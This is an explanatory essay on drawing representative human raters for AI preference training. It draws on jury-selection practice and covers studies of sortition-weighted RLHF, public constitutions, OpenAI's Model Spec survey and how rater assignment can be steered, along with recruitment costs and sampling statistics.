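Repetition seemed a more serious problem. The researchers gave every model the same number of training steps, so a model with a tenth of the data saw each pair ten times as often. The three best-scoring models ranked in the same order by score as by repetition. The Hard Panel and the US sample also changed their models more than the larger datasets did. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers retrained those two models with 2,200 and 2,100 steps instead of 3,538, so that they changed about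 as much as the others. The order stayed the same, and the Hard Panel's score fell only from 2.46 to 2.44.

Repetition doesn't seem to explain why the Hard Panel beat the US sample. With 2,200 steps, training used each Hard Panel pair about 12 times, as often as it had used the US sample's pairs in the main experiment. The Hard Panel still scored 2.44, against the US sample's 2.12. Cutting the US sample's repetition from about 12 to seven made no difference to its score. Repetition could still explain part of both models' lead over the full pool, whose pairs were used only twice.

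The most obvious remaining explanation is luck in who was drawn. The margins of error, about 1.6 percentage points either way for the Hard Panel's 61.8%, come from resampling GPT-5.2's rankings, so they don't account for the chance that another panel would have produced a better or worse model. If 40% of the raters in the pool like cautious answers, that share would typically vary by about four points among random groups of 145 (√(0.4 × 0.6 / 145)). Quotas would reduce the variation only if a preference for caution were related to the seven traits. The researchers could have measured this variation by training models on several panels from the lottery and on several groups of 145 chosen without quotas. If the groups without quotas had done equally well, the demographic match would not have been the cause.

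The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. The researchers didn't restrict the lottery by country because PRISM has too few Americans to fill all the quotas comfortably, so a Polish woman of the right age and religion could take a place meant for an American woman. The panel still did better than the US sample on principles that Americans had approved, which makes it hard to believe that it won by reflecting American values.

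The test may have measured something broader than values. Some clauses are requests for answers that are friendly or easy to understand, which people of almost any background would support. A model can do well on these by writing clearly. The researchers started from models with no training as assistants, which tend to be clumsy in conversation, so any dataset that taught them to hold a conversation would improve their answers.

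GPT-5.2 also wrote the questions and judged the answers, and no people checked its rankings. Its repeated rankings mostly agreed, the position of an answer had little effect, and the longer of two answers won only 53.7% of the time. But a consistent judge can still favor the wrong answers, so it would have been useful to ask some Americans which answers they preferred.

*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a later version of the work presented at ICML in 2026, has a more cautious conclusion. It adds tests of panel size, alternative weights and a second set of preference data. The Hard Panel is still the best on PRISM, but the Soft Panel is more competitive when drawing a panel discards a lot of better data. The paper now describes the correction as "useful but dataset-dependent", and its title no longer includes the word "Democratic". Developers can't safely assume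 from these results that a small panel will train a better model than a weighted pool. For now, the experiment is better evidence that the method is practical than that representativeness improves a model.

Future experiments could use more data, such as Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, also from 2026, introduces the dataset and addresses language models' tendency to give similar answers to the same prompt. No choice of raters can fix this problem, because raters can't express a preference for a kind of answer they aren't shown. Deliberately generating more varied answers made it much easier for models to learn people's varied preferences.

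Sana and colleagues chose the traits, the targets and the test for their experiment. Their lottery drew from people who had already volunteered and finished rating. Nobody was invited by chance, and none of the 145 knew that they were on a panel.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

The 75 clauses came from a project that asked people for principles instead of ratings. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public input into technology, trained a model on the clauses. A survey company, PureSpectrum, recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but it could not match them on race. The paper calls the group a representative sample but does not describe it as a random draw from a list of residents.

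They also excluded people who had neither read about generative AI in the news nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. A March 2023 survey had found that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter could have excluded a large part of the public. A court would not exclude jurors for never having heard of the defendant's line of business; the lawyers would call a witness to explain it.

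The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. Together, the participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and proposals that a constitution could not put into effect, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

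To choose among these, the researchers first used a statistical method to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

group-aware consensus = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree).

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. If 87% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.87 × 0.87, or 0.76. A statement supported by 95% of group A and 71% of group B also has 87% support overall, but it scores 0.95 × 0.71, or 0.67. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the first statement would enter the constitution. The researchers chose that cut-off because it left 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.

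This protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also removes most of what the public disagrees about. A panel's makeup matters least where nearly everyone agrees, so a rough sample might be good enough for finding common ground. A representative panel would be more useful for settling the disputed statements, which this procedure leaves out.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded the rest as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became a request to choose the most respectful response. About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's put more emphasis on impartiality and helping people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

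They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, by human comparison | 6 points | 8 points |
| Harmlessness, by human comparison | 0 points | 22 points |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

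In the human comparisons, raters slightly favoured the model with Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness. Its lead of 22 Elo points corresponds to winning about 53% of the time, and was just large enough to be statistically significant. The difference in helpfulness was not significant. The raters were a convenience sample from Surge AI, a data company, unlike the representative sample that had helped to shape the other model.

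In a test of political opinions, neither model was noticeably closer to the left or the right, but the answers of the model with the public's constitution were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum than the other model's were. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for an impartial model, which wouldn't answer a survey as its users would, so a developer that copied the public's opinions would not have built the chatbot the public wanted.

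The same model was more forthcoming about facts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. That fits the public's emphasis on objectivity, although the researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

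The participants' votes determined how the statements ranked, but the researchers made the final decisions about which statements were eligible, how many to keep and how to word them. The procedure did not require Anthropic to use the model in a product.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI has also consulted the public, but set the terms itself. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 demographically representative Americans what would make AI safe for the public. According to the project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, they were most concerned about relying too heavily on systems that nobody fully understands. OpenAI had promised to consider the results and respond to them, but did not commit to acting on them. Six participants later discussed their concerns with the company.

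A larger exercise in 2025 concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. OpenAI recruited a varied group but doesn't describe drawing anyone at random. It acknowledges that requiring participants to read English, along with other criteria, biased the selection.

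The participants didn't read the Model Spec. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and each participant reviewed 5 to 20 of them. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their choices, in their own language if they preferred. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, the participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

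That figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. The document leaves a lot open to interpretation, and OpenAI had already trained the model that interpreted it on data about human preferences. Some of the model's agreement with people may therefore come from that training rather than from the document. The average also hides that the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, where a different group of participants would be most likely to answer differently.

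OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the rankings, suggested changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The second method wouldn't work with a million participants, though, because one researcher couldn't read all their responses.

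The proposals then went through internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy, product plans and risks the participants had not considered. OpenAI says it is less likely to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the exercise, lists some of the decisions:

| Subject | What participants favoured | What OpenAI decided |
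|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Adopted: the rule now covers any politician, party or campaign |
| Political content tailored to particular people | More of it | Refused, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Allowing it | Postponed until it had better safeguards |

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for refusing tailored political content. Someone ranking four answers to a single prompt sees a user who wants help, not the effect of a million personalised messages before an election. OpenAI notes that participants judged erotica without having to consider the safety of children. To address this, a citizens' assembly would let its members hear from experts and discuss the trade-offs before deciding. OpenAI's participants instead gave quick individual reactions, and its staff deliberated.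 The company didn't ask the participants afterwards whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

The postponement was short, and in October 2025 OpenAI said that it would allow erotica for adults on ChatGPT. After public criticism, its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). The decision matched what many participants had wanted, but OpenAI chose when to make it.

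OpenAI has since followed up the survey with CoVal, for which the same kind of group, about 1,000 people from 19 countries, wrote criteria for good and bad answers. OpenAI published the criteria. Developers could use such criteria in the rubrics they train models on, which would give the public some influence over training. OpenAI presents CoVal mainly as a way to study disagreements and diagnose how models behave, not as a list of correct answers.

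OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists collective alignment as one way of gathering public feedback. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, but the final decision still rests with the company, where staff from several departments approve the text. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026. The 80% agreement from 2025 therefore applies to an older version, and OpenAI would need to repeat the survey to find out whether people agree with the new one.

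## Deciding which rater judges which item

A developer with a representative rater pool still has to decide who judges each item. If religious raters never receive jokes about religion, they can't influence how the model learns to treat such jokes, however many religious raters the pool contains. Courts likewise have to decide which members of an assembled jury pool go to which trial.

### Random order in the courthouse

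Courts deal with this by drawing at random again. According to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Jury Panel*, a court clerk calls for a venire, which arrives from the assembly room with a randomly ordered list of its members. The department's *Selection of Jurors* says the clerk then draws 12 names at random, seats people in that order, and draws another name whenever someone has to be replaced. The Arizona Legislature's *Use of jury management automation systems; random selection* lets courts use software for this if jury managers program it to choose at random.

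The American Bar Association (2005) recommends random selection when courts summon people, form venires (the panels sent to courtrooms), call people for questioning, and choose alternate jurors. Without it, officials could narrow a pool drawn from a broad source list, by accident or on purpose. The association also advises courts to send everyone in the pool to a courtroom once before sending anyone a second time.

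In *R v Tarrant* (1997), the England and Wales Court of Appeal, relying on *R v Ford*, held that jurors must be drawn at random both onto the panel and from the panel to the case. The trial judge, in East London, had feared that someone would intimidate the jurors in a drugs trial. He dismissed a jury because 11 of its 12 members lived in the East End, and had a new one drawn from people at the court with addresses elsewhere. That jury convicted the defendant. The Court of Appeal set the conviction aside, although it saw no sign that the verdict was wrong.

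A random draw also loses its value if someone can ask for another after seeing the result. Texas allowed this in the "jury shuffle", in which either side could have the cards with the prospective jurors' names reshuffled. The order mattered because the court sent home anyone the lawyers had not questioned by the end of the week. Gillman, Graber and Whittington, in *Miller-El v. Dretke*, reprint the Supreme Court's account of the shuffles in one Texas case. When Black people were near the front in the second week, the prosecution asked for a shuffle. In the third week the first four people were Black, and another shuffle moved them to the back. The defence's shuffle then brought them forward again, and the judge refused the prosecution's next request. The shuffles changed only the order of the prospective jurors, and a developer could do much the same by rerunning a random assignment until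 it liked the result.

A predictable order can also cause trouble. One Michigan court drew its jury panel at random but called replacement jurors in numerical order, so a lawyer could look up who was next before deciding whether to strike someone. In *People v. Green*, the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld the conviction because late excuses and deferrals made the next name uncertain, but it told the court to stop using the method.

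### How a swap changes the labels

In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) studied whether a person or organisation, which they call the collector, could influence a model just by choosing who rates what. The collector can't change anyone's answers, the number of items each person judges, or the number of raters per item.

In their example, Alice is more likely than Bob to call a health answer unsafe, and Bob is more likely than Alice to call a political answer unsafe. Suppose the chances are these:

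| Rater | Calls the health answer unsafe | Calls the political answer unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 80% | 30% |
| Bob | 30% | 80% |

If Alice judges the political answer and Bob the health answer, each answer has a 30% chance of an "unsafe" label. If they swap, each has an 80% chance. Each person still judges one answer, and each answer still has one rater. If Alice and Bob belong to the same demographic group, the group counts for each answer also stay the same. Neither rater has lied, and an auditor who checked only those counts would find nothing wrong.

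The swap works because Alice and Bob are strict about different subjects. If Alice called 80% of answers unsafe on any subject and Bob 30%, the expected number of unsafe labels would be 1.1 whichever answer each of them judged. The collector also can't raise the total by giving a generally strict rater more answers, because the workloads are fixed.

In theory, a collector could reverse the majority's preferences by choosing who makes which comparison, even if everyone answers honestly. Liu and colleagues construct an example in which 27 people rank three options, A, B and C. Fifteen prefer A to B, 15 prefer A to C, and 15 prefer B to C. Each person makes one comparison, and nine people make each comparison. A collector who knew everyone's ranking could assign people so that all three comparisons came out six to three against the majority.

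### Steering with past ratings

Someone collecting judgments doesn't know how people will judge a new item, but can guess from how they judged similar ones. Liu and colleagues tested how much influence such guesses give the collector, using existing datasets in which many people had judged the same items. For each training item, they selected only a few of the recorded judgments, as if the others had never been collected. They compared an assignment meant to produce as many "unsafe" judgments as possible with assignments based on random numbers, keeping the workloads and each item's demographic mix the same.

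The researchers then trained a small language model on the selected judgments and counted how many new chatbot conversations it flagged as unsafe. Two of the four designs used different splits of the DICES-350 dataset, and the other two used DICES-990. Three people judged each training item.

| Design | Raters | Training items | Judgments per rater | Change in share flagged, in percentage points | 95% interval |
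|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, first split | 104 | 104 | 3 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| DICES-350, second split | 104 | 104 | 3 | +5.0 | 0.1 to 12.7 |
| DICES-990, smaller | 144 | 144 | 3 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| DICES-990, larger | 144 | 432 | 9 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The last interval includes zero, and the second result is borderline because its interval also includes zero when calculated another way. The 63-point rise is much larger than the change in the training data, where about 35% of the selected judgments were "unsafe" under random assignment and 44% under steered assignment. The model ranked conversations about as well as before, so its scores probably rose together, pushing many conversations over the cut-off. It wrongly flagged 66% of the safe conversations, compared with an average of 11% for models trained on two random assignments.

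The second experiment used 48 people's ratings of how hazardous short driving videos looked. Each person rated 18 of the 288 training videos, and each video had three raters. Liu and colleagues steered an image model's scores up or down by choosing who rated which video. Compared with random assignment, the model's scores for new videos rose by 3.6 points or fell by 3.5 on a 100-point scale. The share of new videos scoring above 50 was about 16% under random assignment, 28% when steered up and 6% when steered down.

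To find out what made the steering work, the researchers changed the information available to the collector. With the correct histories, the upward and downward models differed by 7.0 points. This gap vanished when the researchers kept each person's past deviations from the predicted ratings but shuffled which videos they belonged to. The collector therefore needed to know what each person was strict about, as the example of Alice and Bob suggests.

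A longer history also helped the collector. The gap was 2.3 points with 16 past ratings linked to each person, 4.9 points with 64, and 7.0 with all 288. With 16, the collector did not do clearly better than with somebody else's history. A data company may have thousands of past judgments from a regular rater, but they would be useful only if they covered similar subjects.

### Bad luck and deliberate steering

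Random assignment prevents deliberate steering, but with three raters per item its results can vary widely. In the first split of DICES-350, one random assignment produced models that flagged nothing, and another produced models that flagged 31% of conversations on average. In the larger DICES-990 design, the steered model flagged 5.5 percentage points fewer conversations than the average for two random assignments, but 6.1 points more than the average for six others. Nearly all of that reversal came from changing which random assignments were used for comparison, so the estimate for this design is weak evidence of the effect of steering.

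Using more raters per item would reduce the effect of chance in assigning them. When Liu and colleagues doubled the number of raters per video to six, the share of videos on which two randomly assigned models disagreed fell from 7.5% to 3.9%. But the gap between the upward and downward models barely narrowed, from 7.0 points to 6.3. Hiring more raters seems a poor defence against a collector who knows the raters' habits.

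The experiments replayed old judgments, so they can't show how people would respond to a different mix of tasks. Someone who has just read 20 abusive conversations might judge the next one differently. The trained models only scored existing material, and nobody used those scores to train a chatbot. The experiments also don't show that any company steers its models this way.

### Fixing some assignments in advance

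A company may have good reasons, such as raters' availability or expertise, to keep some control over assignments. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a compromise. A public rule that ignores past judgments sets half the assignments, and the collector chooses the rest. Each person still rated 18 videos, and each video still had three raters.

| Image model | Gap when the collector assigns everything | Gap when the rule fixes half |
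|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 7.0 points | 2.8 points |
| ResNet50 | 9.0 points | 3.5 points |

Fixing half the assignments removed about 60% of the gap. The reduction can exceed half because the fixed assignments fill places the collector would have wanted for other raters.

They didn't train language models under this rule, but they calculated how far a collector who knew every answer in advance could shift the judgments. In the first split of DICES-350, such a collector could have made the share of "unsafe" judgments almost anything from 0% to 100%. Fixing half the assignments narrowed that range, but only to about 50 percentage points.

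Another rule fixed how many videos of each kind a person rated. This reduced the gap to 5.0 points, compared with 6.5 to 7.4 when the researchers scrambled the groups of videos. The same rule didn't clearly help with chatbot conversations, perhaps because the groups didn't match the subjects people disagreed about.

A developer can also correct the model afterwards if they have a separate set of ratings that the collector did not steer. Adding a constant to each video model's scores removed the average shift, but the steered models still flagged different numbers of videos. Rescaling the scores as well left no clear difference.

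### Choosing tasks and matching skills

Raters on open platforms choose among the tasks they qualify for, while a juror can't turn down a contract dispute and pick a murder trial instead. Task choice is convenient for raters, but it can change the labels even if nobody intends it to.

Suppose 20% of a rater pool is religious, and 80% of these raters consider a joke about religion harmful, compared with 30% of the others. If the developer assigns the joke at random, about 40% of its ratings will be "harmful". If raters choose their own tasks instead, and religious raters are three times as likely as the others to choose tasks about religion, they will supply 43% of the joke's ratings. The share of "harmful" ratings will then rise to 51%, which changes the majority answer. If religious raters find the subject upsetting and are only a third as likely as the others to choose it, the share will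 be 34%.

Raters should be able to refuse material that distresses them. When one does, the developer could draw a replacement at random from people with a similar background, much as a clerk draws another name when a juror leaves. This would keep the group the same size, but the people who accept may still differ from those who refuse, so the developer should also count the refusals.

Matching raters to items by skill suits questions of fact. If the question is medical, a random draw among qualified doctors would stop a company from always choosing the most lenient one. Matching by skill makes less sense when an item also raises a question of values. If only doctors judge an answer about fasting, their ratings will reflect their views on how much risk an adult may take as well as their medical knowledge.

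Software can also match raters to items by the raters' opinions. Liu and colleagues mention annotator-centric active learning, which selects raters using their past judgments and the content of the item. Such methods can have legitimate aims, such as finding a wider range of opinions. But a scheduler that learned to send items on each subject to the raters who most often agreed with the client could steer the model without anyone planning it.

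### What an auditor would need

Liu and colleagues recommend that audits record the assignment rules and the information available to the collector, as well as how much each person contributed. In practice, an auditor would probably need:

- the assignment rule, and proof that the company fixed it before anyone judged the items
- a list of what the scheduler could see, especially past judgments
- a coded identity for everyone who received an offer to judge each item, and whether they accepted
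- every judgment, including those the company discarded, with the subject of the item
- a log of every random draw, including any that the company repeated.

The auditor could first check whether some groups rarely judged certain subjects. That would miss a swap between two people in the same group, so the auditor would also have to compare individuals' assignments with their past judgments. Suppose a project has ten pairs of raters like Alice and Bob. About half of random draws would give both members of a given pair the subject each judges more strictly. If this happened in all ten pairs, the auditor should be suspicious, because chance would produce it only once in 1,024 draws. For a larger project, the auditor could use a computer to generate thousands of random assignments with the same workloads and group counts, then check whether the real one was unusual.

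Courts hold jury draws where others can watch, so outsiders can check some of the process. England's *Juries Act 1974* requires a ballot in open court, and Illinois's *705 ILCS 305/20* gives lawyers the right to attend when officials draw jurors by lot for a trial judge. A developer could let an outside auditor run the draw and require a recorded reason for any later change.

The auditor's records would also help a collector who wanted to steer the model. In the first split of DICES-350, when the collector could link 100 past judgments to each rater, steering raised the share of flagged conversations by 57 percentage points compared with two random assignments. When it could link ten, the increase was 8 points. A company should therefore let the auditor see raters' past judgments but keep them from whoever assigns the work.

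## What a randomly drawn rater panel would take: people, money and time

The 145 people on Sana and colleagues' panel had volunteered and finished rating before the lottery picked them. A developer that wanted to draw raters from the whole public would have to write to strangers, persuade some of them to take part, and pay them. It would also have to decide what to use them for, because a panel large enough to check an AI judge is far too small to label all of a model's training data.

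### How many letters to send

In the United States, a developer could start from the Postal Service's list of addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. The developer would write to randomly chosen addresses and ask the adult with the next birthday to take part, so that the most eager person in each household doesn't always answer.

Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* describes a survey that worked this way. Between January and June 2026, the survey firm SSRS wrote to 19,860 addresses. Each envelope had two $1 bills visible from the outside, and people who took part received another $10. SSRS later sent a paper questionnaire and a $5 bill to households that hadn't responded. 5,511 people took part, a response rate of 30% after excluding ineligible addresses, but only 2,473 of them answered online. Raters have to read conversations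 with a chatbot, which is awkward on paper or by phone, so a developer should probably expect about 12 people per 100 addresses.

Fewer people agree to keep taking part. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives the losses for a standing panel, whose members answer surveys repeatedly. About 12% of people respond to the recruitment survey, and 74% of those invited to join agree. Of those who agreed, 40% were still active in August 2026, and 92% of the members asked to take that month's survey did. Multiplying these rates gives an overall response rate of about 3%.

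Citizens' assemblies need even more letters, because they take up whole weekends and the organisers want spare volunteers so that they can meet their quotas. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020 to consider how the country could reach net zero emissions, sent 30,000 invitations to fill 110 places. The table applies all these rates to panels of 145 and 1,000 people.

| What people agree to do | People per 100 letters | Letters for 145 people | Letters for 1,000 people |
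|---|---|---|---|
| Answer one online survey | 12.5 | 1,200 | 8,000 |
| Join a standing panel | 8.9 | 1,600 | 11,300 |
| Still be active later and answer a given survey | 3.3 | 4,400 | 30,600 |
| Serve on a citizens' assembly with quotas | 0.4 | 39,500 | 273,000 |

### A budget for each panel

Suppose each panel member gives four hours over a month, one for training and three for rating, which is enough for 60 comparisons at three minutes each. The developer pays $35 an hour, the rate paid in the debate experiment, and a quarter of the people who join drop out before they finish. Letters, cash and reminders cost $8 per address, technical help costs $40 per person, and staff, software and an outside auditor cost $60,000 whatever the panel's size. Apart from the hourly pay, these costs are guesses, but they show which items matter most.

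| | 145 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Letters needed | 2,200 | 15,000 |
| Recruitment | $17,400 | $120,000 |
| Pay | $20,300 | $140,000 |
| Technical help | $5,800 | $40,000 |
| Staff, software and auditor | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| **Total** | **$103,500** | **$360,000** |
| Judgments | 8,700 | 60,000 |
| Cost per judgment | $11.90 | $6.00 |

An ordinary rater on $35 an hour costs $1.75 per judgment in pay alone, and Lambert estimates that a human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, so the larger panel's cost per judgment is within the normal range. Random recruitment adds $2 per judgment in either panel because each recruit makes 60 judgments. If each recruit made only five, it would add $24 per judgment.

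A developer in a hurry could hire a standing panel instead of recruiting one. RAND, a research institute, charges $37,000 for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 adults. Each person could make about three comparisons in that time, so each judgment would cost just over $12. RAND doesn't sell surveys of fewer than 500 people, so a panel of 145 would need a special arrangement. Short questions are much cheaper. In a survey shared with other clients, RAND charges $2,000 to put one question to 2,000 people, or $1 per answer. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel Omnibus* (2024) lists a similar service at $1,000 a question. A developer could use either service to ask whether a chatbot should give medical advice, but not to have people compare two long answers.

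In *Comparing Health Survey Data Cost and Quality* (2024), Herman, Slaughter and colleagues put nearly the same 100 health questions to members of KnowledgePanel, which Ipsos recruits by random address, and to workers on Mechanical Turk. KnowledgePanel cost $236,178 for 4,134 usable responses, or $57 each, and Mechanical Turk cost $27,146 for 6,750, or $4 each. Both totals include further questions for people with back pain. The Mechanical Turk data took 27 working days of the researchers' own time, compared with 8 for KnowledgePanel. It was also less trustworthy, since 14.4% of the Mechanical Turk workers said they had at least one of two invented illnesses, "syndomitis" and "chekalism", compared with 0.5% of the KnowledgePanel members.

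Courts pay less than any of these. The federal rate of $50 a day is about $6 an hour for an eight-hour day, and courts can pay this little because jurors are required to attend. Citizens' assemblies cost far more per person. In 2024 the town of Gibsons in Canada spent C$84,000 on an assembly of 25 residents, including payments to members, childcare, transport and meals, or C$3,360 per member for 30 hours. At the same rate, 145 people would cost about C$490,000 and 1,000 people C$3.4 million, although a larger assembly would share some costs and a national one would need hotels.

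### Why more people matter more than more judgments each

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers the public would find offensive. A single strict rater will call too many of them offensive. Chew and colleagues separate stable tendencies like this from passing errors, such as a tired rater missing a question they had answered correctly before. More judgments from the same rater average out the passing errors, but only adding other raters can balance that rater's strictness.

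Survey statisticians measure the loss with the **design effect**:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Here m is the number of judgments per rater, and r measures how alike one rater's judgments are. When r is 0, they are no more alike than judgments by different raters, and when r is 1, each rater gives every answer the same rating, so judgments after the first add no information. Dividing the total number of judgments by the design effect gives the number of independent judgments that would carry the same information.

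If r is 0.1 and 100 people make 200 judgments each, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 20,000 judgments carry about as much information as 960 independent ones. If 1,000 people make 20 judgments each, the design effect is 2.9, and the same total carries about as much information as 6,900 independent judgments. The value of r depends on the task, so a developer would have to estimate it in a trial.

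| r | 100 people, 200 judgments each | 1,000 people, 20 judgments each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4,020 | 14,490 |
| 0.1 | 960 | 6,900 |
| 0.3 | 330 | 2,990 |

However many judgments each person makes, the result cannot exceed the number of people divided by r. In Anthropic's early dataset, about 20 people supplied about 130,000 comparisons. If r was 0.1, that many comparisons from even a random sample of 20 people would carry about as much information on public opinion as 200 independent ones.

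A developer can also work out how much to ask of each person. If adding a person costs C and each further judgment costs c, the best number of judgments per person is

m = √((C / c) × (1 − r) / r).

In the budget above, C is $195 per person for recruitment, technical help and training, and c is $1.75 per judgment. With an r of 0.1, the best m is about 32. The larger panel costs $300,000 apart from its fixed expenses. The same money would pay for about 1,200 people making 32 judgments each, which would be worth 7% more than 1,000 people making 60. The gain is small, so the developer can choose the workload mainly to avoid tiring people.

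All this applies to estimates of public opinion, not to questions of fact such as whether a dose of medicine is safe.

### Four uses for a panel

The number of judgments a developer needs depends on the job, so the sizes below are examples. The first three costs use the earlier budget, with 60 judgments per person, and the last uses the cost per member in Gibsons.

| Use | Example | Judgments | People | Cost |
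|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling all the training data | 200,000 comparisons, three raters each | 600,000 | 10,000 | $3.1 million |
| Checking an AI judge | 1,000 comparisons, 15 raters each | 15,000 | 250 | $135,000 |
| Evaluating a finished model | 600 comparisons, ten raters each | 6,000 | 100 | $90,000 |
| Setting rules | 50 disputed rules, every member votes | 7,250 | 145 | C$490,000 |

Having randomly drawn raters label everything would mean sending 150,000 letters, and the developer would have to pay again whenever it needed new data. A large company could afford that. But an AI judge can make 200,000 comparisons for less than $2,000, and many of them will be on matters where nearly everyone agrees.

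It makes more sense to let the AI judge make most of the choices and have the panel check a random sample of them. Each sampled item then needs more than the usual three raters. If 60% of the public prefers answer A, a majority of three randomly chosen people will prefer it only 65% of the time, compared with 79% for a majority of 15. With 1,000 sampled items, the developer could estimate, to within about 2.5 percentage points, how often the AI judge disagrees with the panel's majority, and could see which subjects they disagree on.

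To evaluate a finished model, panel members would compare its answers with those of the previous version. If r is 0.1, 6,000 judgments by 100 people would measure the share who prefer the new model to within about 3.3 percentage points. Spreading the same number of judgments over 300 people would cost $39,000 more and reduce the margin of error to 2.2 points. A developer could repeat this before each major release.

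Setting rules takes the fewest votes per person but the most time, since members have to hear and discuss the arguments. The expense seems easier to justify for rules than for labelling, because a single rule can affect every comparison an AI judge makes.

### Without a summons

Courts lose many of the people they summon, even though they can fine those who don't appear, and a developer can only ask people to take part. ACF's *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* points out that contacting people at random doesn't necessarily produce a random sample.

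The people who are hardest to recruit also have somewhat different opinions. NORC's *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025) reports that letters and phone calls recruited about 6% of households. NORC then took a sample of the households that hadn't joined, sent them a courier package with a better offer, and had interviewers visit them at home. This recruited about 28%. Compared with people who joined at the first request, these late recruits were more conservative, attended church more often, knew less about science and were less interested in the news. A developer that stopped after the first letter would miss many of them, and their views could matter for items about religion or politics.

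People who are recruited may not answer. The American Statistical Association (2026) reported overall response rates of 2.3% to 3.3% for monthly surveys of the AmeriSpeak panel between June and December 2025. In June, 1,163 of the 7,260 members invited responded within the five days allowed. A rater panel should probably give people weeks to respond.

Better pay helps with recruitment, and Pope's *Why isn't everyone doing this?* recommends daily payments and childcare for citizens' assemblies. But spending more on each invitation letter can be wasteful. In a Gallup experiment, adding another $1 in cash to a survey invitation raised the cost of each completed survey by $4.36. Adding a paper form instead lowered the cost by $2.35, because more people replied and fewer letters were needed. A developer could use paper forms to recruit people even if the rating has to happen on a screen.

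Bechtold and Gangl (2024) say the invitation's wording also affects who volunteers, and they recommend testing it beforehand. A letter about "the future of artificial intelligence" may appeal mostly to people who already have strong opinions on it. A letter explaining that members will read everyday questions and say which answer is better, with no technical knowledge needed, might attract a wider group. Some groups will still be hard to reach by post. Goyle, Sherr and McPhee, in *Prepaid cell samples reach underrepresented demographics*, note that samples drawn from addresses alone contain too few Black, Hispanic, younger and poorer adults, and test adding people with prepaid mobile phones.

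### No list of the world or of a model's users

A court has a list of voters in its district, but no comparable list exists for the world's population. A developer's list of accounts is a poor substitute. Someone with two accounts has two chances of selection, while a family sharing one account has one chance between them. People who use the model through another company's app may not be on the list. The list also omits people who never use the model but are affected by it, such as a job applicant whose letter an employer summarises with it.

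Survey organisations that lack a complete list can draw their sample in stages. NORC divided the United States into 1,917 areas, selected 126 of them, and then selected neighbourhoods within those. Where the postal list was inadequate, its staff listed the homes in person. A developer could do the same worldwide by drawing regions, then towns, then households, at much greater expense. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assemblies worldwide* lists global assemblies on climate change and the ocean. A panel of 1,000 in proportion to the world's population would include only about 40 Americans, so a developer that also wanted reliable figures for the United States would need a separate sample there.

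Language also excludes people. Pew Research Center's surveys are in English and Spanish, so someone who reads only Vietnamese can't take part even if the draw picks their address. Translating the material would let more people take part but could change what they are judging, since a joke that offends in English may only be puzzling in Vietnamese. It would be better to recruit Vietnamese speakers to rate a model's Vietnamese answers in the original.

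### Training, fatigue and turnover

New members would need practice with the screen and an explanation of the question. The trainer should use uncontested examples, so that members don't learn which answers the company prefers.

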